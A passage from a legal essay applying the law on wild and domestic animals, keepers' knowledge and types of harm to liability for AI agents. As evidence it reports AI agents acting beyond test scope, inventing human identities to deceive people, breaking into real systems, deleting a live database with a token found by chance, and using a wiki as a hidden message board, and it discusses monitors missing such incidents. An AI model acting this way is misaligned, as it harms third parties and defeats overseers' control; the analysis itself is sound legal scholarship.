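In the Harvard Gazette in July 2026, Jordi Weinstock described a classification designed for AI agents that places them on two scales, domesticity and dangerousness. It grew out of a reading group on autonomous vehicles that Weinstock led at Harvard eight years earlier. Domesticity is an agent's relationship to a responsible person, or how far anyone can control it. Dangerousness is how much harm the agent can do, which increases greatly if it has access to money. Weinstock gives one example for each combination.

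| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: the Air Canada chatbot that offered an unwanted discount | Fox: the agent that attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pitbull: AI systems used by armed forces | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock uses "wild" to mean ownerless, so only the dangerousness scale resembles the legal test. A circus tiger is dangerous and has a clear owner, so it would count as a pitbull in this framework but as a wild animal in court. An abandoned Pomeranian has no owner but is still a domestic animal in law.

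The framework is useful because it separates the question of whether a victim can find somebody to sue from the question of how much harm the agent can do, which are easy to confuse. It could also help websites decide what to allow. Weinstock suggests, for example, that an online shop might let agents browse but not buy. But calling an agent a pitbull should not entitle its keeper to the rules for domestic animals. An army's autonomous weapon has a clear owner and could still belong in the wild class.

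### Model, tools or deployment

An animal's boundaries are clear, but an AI agent's are not, because it combines a model with software tools, passwords and instructions that may come from several companies. A court could classify the model alone, the model with its tools and permissions, or the particular deployment.

Classifying agents by their underlying model is the closest equivalent to classifying animals by species. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a test of one copy provides evidence about the others, and operators would know in advance which rule applied to them. But one model may run both a travel agency's booking agent and a security firm's agent for probing clients' networks. If that model were classified as wild, the rule for wild animals would apply to the travel agency as well as the security firm.

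Classifying the deployment would spare the travel agency. The court would consider what this agent did for this operator, under these instructions, and whether it had misbehaved before. The circus made a similar argument for its elephants. But nobody could be sure of the agent's class until trial, and the victim would have to reconstruct the agent's setup from records the operator holds. To choose the class, the judge would also have to weigh much of what decides whether the operator was negligent.

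Classifying the model together with its tools and permissions reflects the fact that it can do more harm with a bank account than without one. But permissions can either add to what an agent can do or restrain it. The ability to send payments adds to it, while a rule that the agent may visit only airline websites is a restraint. Both the American and the English definitions concern the animal "unless restrained", so a tiger in a strong cage is still wild. If restrictions counted, an operator could move its agent into the domestic class by setting tight limits, and would keep the benefit of that class after the agent had broken through them.

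The best solution is probably to classify an agent by its model first, then allow its tools to move it into the wild class but never allow restrictions to move it out. A modest model connected to a power station's controls could then be wild even if the model alone was not. A model able to break into well-defended networks would be wild even if it were deployed at a travel agency.

Strict liability costs the travel agency little unless its agent does harm, so the rule is less harsh than it seems. The agency could also use a weaker model, since booking a hotel does not require the ability to break into networks. A wild class encourages operators to make that choice, which is one of the better reasons for having one.

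### Capability tests as a sorting rule

People learned from long experience which animals were dangerous. No one has that experience with a model released last month, but developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities.

Suppose the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds a simulated company network and hardens it against attack. It switches off a new model's safeguards and tells the model to break in. The model takes over the whole network without human help, which the developer's previous model could not do. The developer gives the new model the highest rating on its own scale of cyber risk, a level OpenAI calls "Critical".

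A model's ability to take over a hardened company network with its safeguards off would be good evidence for the second element of the English definition. That element covers an animal whose attacks would be severe even if they are unlikely, and a model with this ability can do severe damage. Turning off the safeguards is like removing a tiger's cage, and a judge has to imagine the animal without its cage.

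The result would be less conclusive if nobody was defending the simulated network, since a real company might notice the attack and stop it. Such a test also measures what a model can do when told to attack, not how often it would attack unprompted. The American definition requires that harm be likely, so an American court would also need evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The developer's own rating would be a poor basis for liability. If every operator of a "Critical" model were strictly liable, customers would prefer models with lower ratings, so developers would have a reason to rate their own models lower. An independent institute would be under less pressure to do so.

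In English law, the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 lists the kinds of animal whose keepers need a licence and insurance. Mulheron expects courts to treat the listed animals as dangerous species under the Animals Act 1971 too. A government could keep a similar list of AI models and add any that exceeded a fixed threshold in independent tests.

Officials would have to update the list often. A new model may have abilities its predecessor lacked, and it would stay off the list until somebody tested it.

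Such tests are more reliable for classifying a model as wild than for ruling that out. A model that takes over a hardened network has demonstrated a dangerous ability, but one that fails may still be dangerous in a way the testers did not check, such as fraud. A low score should therefore not be enough to classify a model as domestic.

### Lior's objection

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that classifying AI systems as wild or domestic is arbitrary because nobody can see how they reach their decisions. A domestic animal has been domesticated or comes from obedient stock, but AI systems show no such signs. All AI systems are domesticated in a technological sense, since people programmed and trained them for particular tasks, yet even those with innocent purposes can be highly unpredictable. Lior accepts that autonomous weapons would be easy to classify as wild.

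Lior also considers it pointless to classify AI systems as wild or domestic, because both classes are likely to lead to strict liability. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable from the start, and the keeper of a domestic animal becomes strictly liable once they learn that it is dangerous. Lior prefers to treat AI systems like employees.

The argument that both classes lead to the same result underrates the knowledge requirement. The man whose hand the camel crushed would probably have won if the law had classed camels as wild, and so would Rhodes if the court had put rams in a dangerous class. Both received nothing because the animals were domestic and neither man proved that the keeper knew the animal was dangerous. An animal's class therefore decides who bears the loss from its first attack. First accidents may be especially common with AI agents, because developers replace models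 so often that many will do harm before anyone knows their faults.

Opacity is a stronger argument, but animals are opaque too. The Court of Appeal classified camels without knowing what goes on in a camel's mind. It relied partly on a keeper at the zoo in Regent's Park, who had never known one to bite, even though visitors could easily put their hands through the railings to feed the camels. A court could likewise classify an AI model from records of its behaviour in tests and in use, without being able to explain any single decision it made.

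Lior is right that some classifications will be uncertain, and more of them may be uncertain for AI than for animals. The Law Reform Commission of Ireland noted that it was unclear which trait courts had used to classify animals (being wild, untamed, foreign or dangerous). This seldom mattered, because a lion is all four in Ireland and a cat is normally none of them. To find a hard case, the commission had to imagine a circus zebra, which might be wild and foreign but neither untamed nor dangerous.

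Many AI agents, like the zebra, would count as wild under some of the possible criteria and domestic under others. A popular coding agent may be familiar and usually obedient but still able to break into a company's network. A court would have to decide whether its familiarity or its danger mattered more.

### When dangerous agents become common

Under section 22 of the Restatement, a kind of animal that people generally domesticate cannot be wild, however dangerous it is. The English definition has the same effect for animals commonly domesticated in the British Islands. Similarly, under section 20 of the Restatement, an activity in common use is not "abnormally dangerous", even if it remains highly risky when everyone takes care.

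Some farm animals came to be accepted even though they were dangerous. The Washington Court of Appeals quoted an earlier edition of the Restatement, which described the danger from bulls, stallions and rams as "a normal incident of civilized life". Farmers needed these animals and had kept them for as long as anyone could remember.

AI agents could move out of the wild class much faster than animals do. Once most offices use them, operators can argue that agents are commonly domesticated, and a judge might agree without considering how capable they have become. A ram today is much like a ram a century ago, but a developer can replace the model behind an AI product with a far more capable one while keeping the product's name and customers. Victims could then lose the protection of strict liability just as agents become able to do more harm.

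The case for taking common use into account is reasonable for animals but weaker for powerful agents. When a large part of the population keeps dogs, many people both create the risk and benefit from it, so strict liability would often just move money between neighbours. Over time, people also learn how a familiar animal behaves and how to protect themselves. But a company whose network an agent breaks into may not use agents at all, and it has no chance to learn how a model released the week before behaves.

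The English definition of "species" offers a partial solution because it includes varieties. If each version of a model is a separate variety, a new version has no history of common use when it appears, and the old version's popularity does not count towards making it domestic. But a new version may become common within weeks because the developer moves its customers to it. A legislature could therefore set a level of capability above which a model remains wild however many people use it. Parliament has singled out dangerous varieties of a familiar animal before, though through criminal law. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 makes it an offence to own certain types of dog without registering them.

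## Establishing what the keeper knew

If a court puts an AI agent in the domestic class, a victim who relies on strict liability must then prove scienter (from the Latin for "knowingly"). Victims of wild animals did not have to prove it, because the common law presumed that anyone who kept an animal such as a bear knew it was dangerous.

### One free bite

In *Cox v Burbidge* (1863), a horse strayed onto a public road and, for no known reason, kicked a child who was playing there. The Court of Common Pleas held that the owner did not have to pay, because horses do not ordinarily kick children and there was no evidence that he knew this one might. He may have been careless to let the horse stray, but the judges did not think an owner should expect a loose horse to kick a child.

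An owner who has seen his dog snarl and snap at visitors has been warned that it may bite, even if it has never bitten anyone. A careless owner may also be liable in negligence for a first bite. The common summary of the rule, that every dog gets one free bite, is therefore too generous to owners.

Under section 23 of the US Restatement (Third) of Torts, an owner or possessor who "knows or has reason to know" that an animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category is strictly liable for physical harm that results from those tendencies.

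American lawyers distinguish "reason to know" from "should know". Under the previous Restatement, a person has reason to know a fact if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it. If he should know a fact, he may have to find it out. When a dog lunges at every visitor, an owner who sees this has reason to know that it may bite, even if he tells himself it won't, but an owner who is always out when visitors call may not have reason to know.

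### The goring ox

Under biblical law, liability also depended on what the owner knew, but a first victim could sometimes be compensated. Under Exodus 21, if one man's ox kills another's, the two men sell the live ox and divide both the money and the dead animal. If people already knew that the ox gored and its owner had not kept it in, he must replace the dead ox in full. When an ox kills a person, an owner who had no warning loses only the ox, but one who ignored a warning may be put to death or have to pay a ransom.

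The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law compiled around 200 CE, develops this into a scale of damages. The owner of an ox with no record of goring pays half the damage, but never more than the ox is worth. After witnesses have testified against the ox on three days (or, according to another rabbi, about three gorings), the owner counts as forewarned and pays in full. An ox can also lose its bad record. One rabbi says this happens when children can touch it without being gored. Owners of wolves, lions and bears count as forewarned from the start.

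Half damages would have given the child in *Cox* some compensation. The cap would work badly for software, because a copy of an agent may cost almost nothing. A legislature that wanted to borrow the scheme could drop the cap and make the keeper pay a fixed share of any loss that occurs before the first proven warning.

Under the Mishnah, a warning covers only the kind of harm the animal has already done. An ox with a record of goring other oxen does not count as forewarned the first time it gores a different kind of animal. The same limit is sensible for AI agents, since an agent that has deleted files without permission may never have made an unauthorised payment.

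### Section 2(2) of the Animals Act

In England, the Animals Act 1971 replaced the common-law rules on scienter. Under section 2(2), the keeper of an animal that does not belong to a dangerous species is strictly liable if the claimant proves three things:

- (a) The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
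- (b) That likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only "at particular times or in particular circumstances".
- (c) The keeper knew of those characteristics.

Condition (a) is usually the easiest to prove for a large animal. The High Court explained in *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022) that "likely" means reasonably to be expected. Judges must assess the likelihood as it stood before the accident, and cannot assume that severe injury was likely just because the claimant was severely injured.

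Condition (b) concerns the source of the danger. A dog that attacks people without provocation meets it because most dogs do not attack unprovoked. An ordinarily gentle dog that bites while guarding her puppies can also meet it, because many dogs become fierce at such times.

Condition (c) requires actual knowledge, so it is narrower than the American "reason to know" standard. But it is also met if an employee who had charge of the animal knew, or if a child under sixteen in the keeper's household, who was also a keeper of the animal, knew.

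Judges have complained about the drafting of section 2(2) for decades. According to Mulheron, the government consulted in 2009 on changing the Act and two bills have been proposed, but Parliament has not changed it.

### Mirvahedy v Henley

The leading case on condition (b) is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Andrew and Susan Henley kept three horses in a field in Devon. One night in August 1996, something frightened the horses so badly that they pushed over an electric wire fence and the wooden fence around it. Nobody found out what it was. The horses ran 300 yards up a track and almost a mile along a minor road to a busy dual carriageway, where one of them crashed into the car of Hossein Mirvahedy, who was seriously injured.

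Mirvahedy argued that the Henleys were negligent because they had not fenced the field properly. The trial judge rejected this, and Mirvahedy did not appeal on that point. He also claimed under section 2(2), which does not depend on fault. He lost that claim at trial but won it in the Court of Appeal, and the Henleys appealed to the House of Lords.

By then, nobody disputed that a runaway horse was likely to cause this kind of damage, or that the Henleys knew how horses behave when terrified. The dispute was about whether condition (b) covered bolting, which is normal behaviour for a horse after such a fright.

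The House of Lords decided for Mirvahedy by three to two, which Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* called the narrowest of margins. The majority relied on the words "except at particular times or in particular circumstances". Horses do not normally panic and run through obstacles, but they do when seriously frightened. This satisfied condition (b), so the Henleys were liable even though their fencing was adequate.

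The trial judge had seen that, on this interpretation, condition (b) might exclude almost nothing, because every event happens at a particular time and in particular circumstances. Lord Nicholls, one of the majority, accepted that most dangerous behaviour would satisfy the condition but gave an example that would not. If a cow stumbles and falls on someone, the injury is likely to be severe because cows are heavy, but they are heavy all the time, not only in particular circumstances.

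Lord Slynn and Lord Scott dissented. They thought the keeper of an ordinary horse should not be strictly liable when it behaves as ordinary horses do. Lord Nicholls agreed that each side had respectable policy arguments. A person who chooses to keep an animal he knows can be dangerous might fairly bear the risk. On the other hand, everyone might have to accept the ordinary risks of living among familiar animals. He thought Parliament should choose between these arguments and judges should interpret the choice it had made.

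### How later cases apply and limit the rule

The Court of Appeal applied *Mirvahedy* in *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), after a horse named Ivor reared and seriously injured its rider. According to New Law Journal, because Ivor was found to have the characteristic of rearing and severe injury was likely, the danger would inevitably be traced to that characteristic. It was enough for the keeper to know that horses sometimes rear in such circumstances, even without knowing that Ivor had reared before.

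Other decisions have kept the rule from covering every accident involving a horse. In *Clark v Bowlt* (2006), a ridden horse that had shown no sign of panic moved into a passing car. The Court of Appeal held that the owner was not liable under section 2, because a calm horse under a rider's control was not likely to cause such damage.

*Schoultz v Ball* shows how much can depend on an animal's state of mind. At about 3.37 one morning in December 2015, a taxi hit a loose mare named Lowri on the A3 near Esher, and a passenger, Sofia Schoultz, suffered a severe brain injury. Lowri's owner, Vicki Ball, accepted that she knew frightened horses may run, but denied that Lowri had been frightened.

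According to Horse & Hound, the judge found that the horses had probably walked out over collapsed and badly installed fencing. Something seems to have startled them along the way, but they recovered quickly, and Lowri was probably standing calmly when the taxi hit her. The claim against Ball failed because a calm horse in the road did not have the dangerous characteristic that Schoultz relied on. Claims against the taxi driver and the woman who ran the field had already been resolved.

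The Henleys were strictly liable despite their adequate fencing, while Ball was not strictly liable even though her horse had walked over a collapsed fence. These outcomes are consistent because strict liability under section 2(2) concerns dangerous behaviour, and bad fencing is a matter of negligence. Similarly, an AI agent's operator could be strictly liable if the agent broke through good controls, but not if it wandered through poor controls and got in somebody's way without behaving dangerously.

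### Laws that do not require knowledge

Legislatures have often dropped the knowledge requirement for dogs. California makes a dog's owner liable if the dog bites someone who is in a public place or lawfully on private property, whether or not the owner knew the dog was vicious. In England, section 3 of the Animals Act makes the keeper of a dog liable if it kills or injures livestock, again without proof of knowledge. These laws make an easily identified person pay for a common and well-understood kind of harm.

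New York's dog-bite statute covers medical costs. LawFuel's *New York's Dual-Path Dog Bite Liability* explains that, from 2006 until April 2025, a victim who wanted other damages from the owner had to prove that the owner knew or should have known of the dog's vicious tendencies. This rule came from *Bard v Jahnke* (2006), in which a breeding bull loose in a dairy barn badly injured a carpenter whom nobody had warned. The state's highest court held that the carpenter could not sue the bull's owner in negligence, because an owner's carelessness in keeping a domestic animal did not matter if he had no reason to know it was dangerous.

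The New York Court of Appeals abandoned the rule in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025). In December 2018, Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was handing a parcel to Stephen Goodfellow at his front door when his 70-pound dog slipped past him and bit her shoulder. She needed several operations. The Goodfellows said they had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth.

Two other postal workers gave a different account. They said that when they delivered to the house, the dog snarled, slammed into the windows and tried to bite them through the glass. Both said that anyone at home would have noticed. The lower courts dismissed Flanders's case partly because nobody had shown that the Goodfellows were at home when this happened. The Court of Appeals disagreed and held that a jury could decide whether the Goodfellows should have known about the dog's behavior.

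The court also allowed Flanders to pursue a negligence claim. New York had been unusual in refusing such claims, which some 36 states allowed by 2015, and its courts had added exceptions that were hard to defend. A farmer could be held liable for negligence for letting a cow wander onto a road, but that rule did not cover dog owners. A veterinary clinic could be held liable for negligence involving a dog in its care, even though the dog's owner could not.

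A victim in New York can now argue strict liability, negligence or both. Knowledge is therefore less important after *Flanders*, though strict liability still requires it. The court did not decide whether the Goodfellows had been negligent, and left the trial court to consider whether there was enough evidence to proceed.

### What counts as an agent's first bite

An AI agent may reveal a dangerous tendency in tests long before it harms a stranger. The postal workers' evidence in *Flanders* is a good guide to how courts might treat such tests. Although the glass held every time, the dog's behaviour behind it suggested what would happen once somebody opened the door. A developer whose agent tries to break out of its sandbox has had the same kind of warning, even if the agent never gets out.

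When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it and what faults they found. The card is strong evidence of what the developer knew, because the developer wrote it. Its value as evidence against an operator depends on how specific it is. A warning that the model may behave unexpectedly is about as informative as a warning that dogs can bite. If the card describes the model using passwords it came across by chance, an operator who leaves passwords within its reach has had a useful warning.

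A public incident is better evidence that operators knew of a risk, because more of them will have heard about it. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on its tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, adds that agents in the test invented human identities to deceive people.

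After that report, an operator who gave Mythos 5 a hacking task in similar conditions could hardly deny having reason to know what it might do. But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models. A travel agency that ran the model with safeguards on to book hotels could argue that the report gave it no reason to expect similar behavior. The Mishnah's rule about an ox that gores only other oxen would support the agency, at least until a similar incident happened in ordinary use.

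Keepers may also try to blame the surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

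A broken gate explains how a dog reached the road but not why it bit someone there. Likewise, the configuration error explains how the models reached real systems but not what they did next, though the false instructions may explain part of that. Even on the explanation most favorable to the models, Anthropic learned that they might attack a real system when told it was simulated. Under *Mirvahedy*, that tendency could be a characteristic that appears in particular circumstances, and anyone who runs such tests can foresee those circumstances.

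### One copy's conduct as a warning about another

Misconduct by one copy of an AI model is much stronger evidence about the other copies, which share its weights, than a bite by one Labrador is about other Labradors. English law already accepts a weaker inference than the one between copies, since a keeper who knows how frightened horses generally behave does not need to have seen his own horse behave that way to meet the knowledge requirement.

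Treating the first incident as a warning only prevents the keepers of the model's other instances from claiming ignorance. It does not punish those instances. Krook objects to punishing a whole model for what one instance did, because the others are "innocent", but that objection has little force here.

The inference from one copy's behavior to another's weakens when the copies have different tools or instructions, and it may fail when the developer releases a new version. Retraining can remove a bad tendency, leave it in place or make it worse. A reasonable rule would treat an earlier version's misconduct as a warning about its successor unless the developer had tested the new version and found the fault gone. The Mishnah similarly lets an ox lose its status as dangerous if children touch it and it does not gore them.

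In American law, shared weights can make section 23 harder to apply, because it covers only dangerous tendencies that are abnormal for the animal's category. Every copy of a model has the same tendencies, so none would be abnormal if the category were that single model. If the category were coding agents in general, a model that often steals passwords would be abnormal as long as its competitors did not. A claimant relying on section 23 should therefore argue for a broad category, although a narrow one would make it easier to have an unusually capable version classified as wild.

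### When the developer knows and the user does not

A developer may have thousands of test records that its customers never see. Under section 2(2)(c), those records would not show that a customer knew anything. The Act counts the knowledge of a keeper's employee who had charge of the animal, but a developer is not its customer's employee. A small business that rented an agent without hearing of its faults would probably not be strictly liable.

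The victim can still claim against the developer if the developer is also a keeper, as it arguably is while it runs the model on its own servers. Each keeper's liability then depends on what that keeper knew. This gives the right result when a developer hides a fault, because the developer pays and the user who could not have known does not. Moody says that OpenAI seems to have known for many months, before it told the public, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Users could not have learned from the incident during that time.

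If the developer does disclose a fault, the operator may become liable as well. A bank that deploys an agent to move money should read the system card and the reports of serious incidents, but expecting the same of a retired teacher who uses an agent to pay bills would be unrealistic. A court could account for this difference by asking what information each of them actually had and how clearly the developer had presented it. A warning on page 150 should count for little against the teacher. It should not free the developer from liability either, since a warning to customers does not protect strangers.

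What one employee knows can also fail to reach the rest of a company. Section 2(2)(c) would cover an engineer who was in charge of an agent and saw it misbehave, even if the engineer never told a manager. It might not cover a researcher in another department who tested the same model but was not in charge of the agent. The section is even harder to apply if monitoring software raised an alarm that nobody read, because it refers to what a person knew. An American court could find that the company had the information and therefore had reason to know. This difference matters most for companies that use the most automation to monitor their agents.

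### How well developers can know their models

Developers hold more records than people can read. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of its four incidents. It missed the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, because the search had left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other incidents as serious as these four.

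For seven months, Anthropic held a record of an incident that nobody there appears to have noticed. It did not have the actual knowledge that section 2(2)(c) requires. An American court might find that it had reason to know, or that it should have known. One of the postal workers in *Flanders* made a similar point when he said the owners would have known about their dog if they had surveillance footage of the deliveries.

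Developers also look for tendencies that have not yet caused an incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend. It considers known misalignment separately from misalignment Anthropic might have missed, and distinguishes tendencies that affect a model's behaviour generally from those that appear only in certain contexts. Anthropic judged the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment to be low, but noted as a limitation that some forms might be more harmful and harder to find than it expected.

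In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause it. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

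METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's doubts are credible partly because it broadly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk.

If METR is right, a developer can test a model at length and still honestly not know that it has a dangerous tendency. That would be a good defence under section 2(2)(c), because knowing that tests may miss something is different from knowing what they missed. The scienter rule will therefore work better for faults that have appeared at least once than for the faults that worry METR most. The internal version of the report contained examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so operators who see only the public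 version know even less than the developer.

### Sporadic misbehaviour

Krook doubts that a reworked Animals Act would always make the user of an AI agent liable. An agent may never have behaved dangerously before, and if misalignment is "random and sporadic", users will struggle to know that their agent is dangerous. Krook concedes that the danger may well be known in many cases, and expects more of these risks to become common knowledge over time.

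*Mirvahedy* provides a stronger answer than that concession. A keeper can have knowledge of sporadic behaviour by knowing the circumstances in which it tends to occur. The Henleys only had to know that horses bolt when something frightens them enough. They did not have to know that their horses would bolt that night, and nobody ever discovered why they did. Likewise, a keeper who knows that a model sometimes oversteps its limits when a hard task is going badly does not need to predict which task will lead to this.

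In the UK tests, nine of 43 runs went out of bounds. Nobody could have said in advance that the next run would, but a keeper who repeated the test knowing those figures would know that about one run in five might. The Henleys probably faced a much smaller chance of a stampede on any given night.

This answer does not work for every kind of fault. Suppose that every copy of a model deletes a random file once in every million actions, whatever the task or user. The fault is normal for that model, because every copy has it, and it is not confined to particular circumstances, because it can happen at any time. It resembles the weight of the cow in Lord Nicholls's example, and the keeper might escape liability under section 2(2) even if he knew the exact rate. A claimant could reply that each deletion happens at a particular time, but that is the argument that troubled the trial judge. Negligence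 or product liability would suit such a fault better.

American claimants would get less help from *Mirvahedy*. Section 23 covers only tendencies that are abnormal for the category, so it would not cover a horse that bolts as any horse might. If most agents fail in the same way under pressure, someone harmed by one would normally have to prove negligence or persuade the court that such agents belong in the wild class.

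### The incentive not to look

If liability depends on knowledge, keepers have a reason to avoid learning about their animals. The Court of Appeals observed in *Flanders* that the old rule gave owners little reason to find out about tendencies that might cause harm. The problem could be worse with AI developers, who can choose how much to test and how many records to keep.

Suppose there is a one in five chance that a new model has a fault that would cause £10 million of harm to strangers. A test that would reveal the fault costs £100,000 and repairing the fault costs £1 million, so testing, with repair if necessary, costs the developer £300,000 on average. If the developer is liable only for faults it actually knew about, and no other claim is available, it pays nothing if it doesn't test. If it is also liable for faults it should have known about, not testing costs it £2 million on average,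 so testing is cheaper.

Under a "reason to know" standard, a developer gains nothing by ignoring alarms, complaints and test results it already has, because a reasonable person would draw the obvious conclusion from them. The standard does much less about a developer that never runs the test, since that developer has no results to draw a conclusion from. A "should know" standard, which New York applies to dog owners, reaches further because it can require a keeper to investigate.

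Developers have other reasons to look for incidents, including their reputations and the fear of a much larger accident. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after it had disclosed three incidents, and notified everyone affected by the four it found. A rule based on actual knowledge would leave a company that searched this thoroughly more exposed to liability than a competitor that deleted its logs. Courts can reduce that unfairness by treating deleted logs, or a failure to run tests that other developers run, as evidence that a keeper should have known.

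The Mishnah offers another solution, because it let witnesses establish that an ox was dangerous even if its owner did not want to hear about it. A public register of serious AI incidents could do the same for AI models. Once an incident was registered, every operator of the model involved would count as forewarned about that kind of harm. The register would have to accept reports from victims and independent testers, since developers and operators would have good reason not to report their own incidents.

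## Checking that the harm is of a kind the rules cover

A claimant who has identified the keeper and classified the agent can still lose because of the kind of harm involved. Strict liability generally covers only harm that comes from the animal's characteristic danger. A second limit is that the animal rules compensate for injury and physical damage, whereas AI agents mostly cause harm by destroying data, moving money and interrupting business.

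### The sleeping bear

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the version before the current one, uses a tame bear to show that strict liability covers only harm from an animal's characteristic danger (quoted in Simons, 2009, *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*). If the bear mauls someone, its keeper is liable even if he took every precaution. If it escapes and falls asleep on a road, and a careful driver hits it on a dark night, the keeper is liable only if he kept it negligently.

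The Restatement's reason is that the keeper of a wild animal has created "a danger not normal to the locality". A bear that mauls people fits that description, but a bear that is only a large obstacle on a dark road does not, because a fallen tree or a stray cow would cause the same crash. In 2013, New York's highest court held that a driver's claim over a crash with a stray cow depended on ordinary negligence and not on whether the cow was vicious, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Normal Negligence Theories Apply to Injury Resulting from Animal Wandering Off* (2013).

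For domestic animals, section 23 of the current Restatement has the same limit. The owner of a dog known to bite is not strictly liable to a visitor who trips over it in the hall. For wild animals, the earlier Restatement also extended strict liability to harm from an individual animal's abnormal tendencies if the keeper knew of them. Under that rule, a keeper who knew that his bear liked to sleep on roads might be strictly liable to the driver.

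English law covers more kinds of harm for dangerous species. Section 2(1) of the Animals Act makes the keeper liable for "any damage" the animal causes. According to the *Street on Torts* chapter *Animals*, this includes damage done by an elephant that stumbles, and psychiatric illness in someone who suddenly comes across a cobra. An English court might make the bear's keeper pay the driver if it accepted that a sleeping bear had caused the crash. For other species, the damage must be linked to particular characteristics of the animal, which is why it mattered in *Mirvahedy* that the horses had panicked.

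### The characteristic danger of an AI agent

No court has settled what the characteristic danger of an AI agent is. Defining it as unexpected behaviour would include every software bug, while defining it as breaking into computers would leave out an agent that wrecks a system it had permission to use.

An incident in April 2026 suggests a definition between these two. PocketOS, a small company, makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Its founder describes the incident in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test version of the company's system when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had come across in an unrelated file. The volume held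 the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's account agrees about what the agent did. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Abdelwahab adds that agents work from an interpretation of their task, which can drift, and that they often fail to distinguish a test system from a live one. Railway had a reason to stress the agent's part, since its own software had carried out the deletion immediately. But Crane, who blamed Railway heavily, describes the agent's choice the same way.

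The characteristic danger of an AI agent is best defined as the risk that, in trying to advance its task, it will take a harmful step nobody asked for. A court could test for this by asking whether ordinary software with the same access and instructions would have caused the same harm.

Suppose a food company tells an agent to reduce the electricity bill it shares with the other tenants of its building. The agent finds a neighbour's password on the building's control system and uses it to switch off the neighbour's freezers, spoiling £40,000 worth of fish. Ordinary scheduling software would not have looked for a password. This harm comes from the characteristic danger, so if the agent belonged to the wild class, the food company would be strictly liable however good its controls were.

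Now suppose the agent has finished its work and is idle when a faulty fan causes the computer it runs on to overheat and catch fire. The fire destroys the same fish. The computer would have caught fire whatever program was on it, so the agent is like the sleeping bear. The neighbour would have to prove that the food company had been careless, for instance by ignoring a warning about the fan.

Some cases will depend on why the agent acted. If it crashed the freezers' control system by checking the temperature too often, a badly written script could have done the same. If it sent the same requests in order to disable a limit that was blocking its task, the harm would come from the characteristic danger. The evidence would be in the operator's logs, so a court could presume that the characteristic danger caused the harm unless the operator produced the logs.

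If a legislature put a model in the wild class only because the model could take over computer networks, an operator could argue that the characteristic danger was limited to break-ins. The statute should therefore name the characteristic danger.

Copying the English rule on "any damage" would avoid these arguments, but the American limit is the better one to copy. The English rule suits agents less well than it suits animals such as elephants, because a business may give an agent thousands of routine tasks a day. Under that rule, the business could be strictly liable for accidents that a competitor using ordinary software would have to pay for only if it had been careless.

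### The rule for straying livestock

A farmer whose cattle stray can be strictly liable even if the cattle are gentle. Under section 21 of the Restatement (Third), the owner or possessor of livestock or other animals, except dogs and cats, is strictly liable for physical harm the animals cause by intruding on someone else's land. In England, under section 4 of the Animals Act, the person in possession of straying livestock is liable for damage to the land and to the occupier's property on it. Section 4A now has a similar rule for horses.

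Section 4 also allows the occupier to recover the reasonable cost of keeping the animals until they can be returned and of finding out who they belong to. A similar rule for AI agents would be valuable, because a company that finds a stranger's agent in its network may spend a lot on isolating it and tracing its operator.

The court in *Carver v. Ford* (Animal Legal & Historical Center) noted that a livestock owner should not be responsible for "every conceivable harm" an intruding animal causes, and that many courts limit liability to foreseeable risks.

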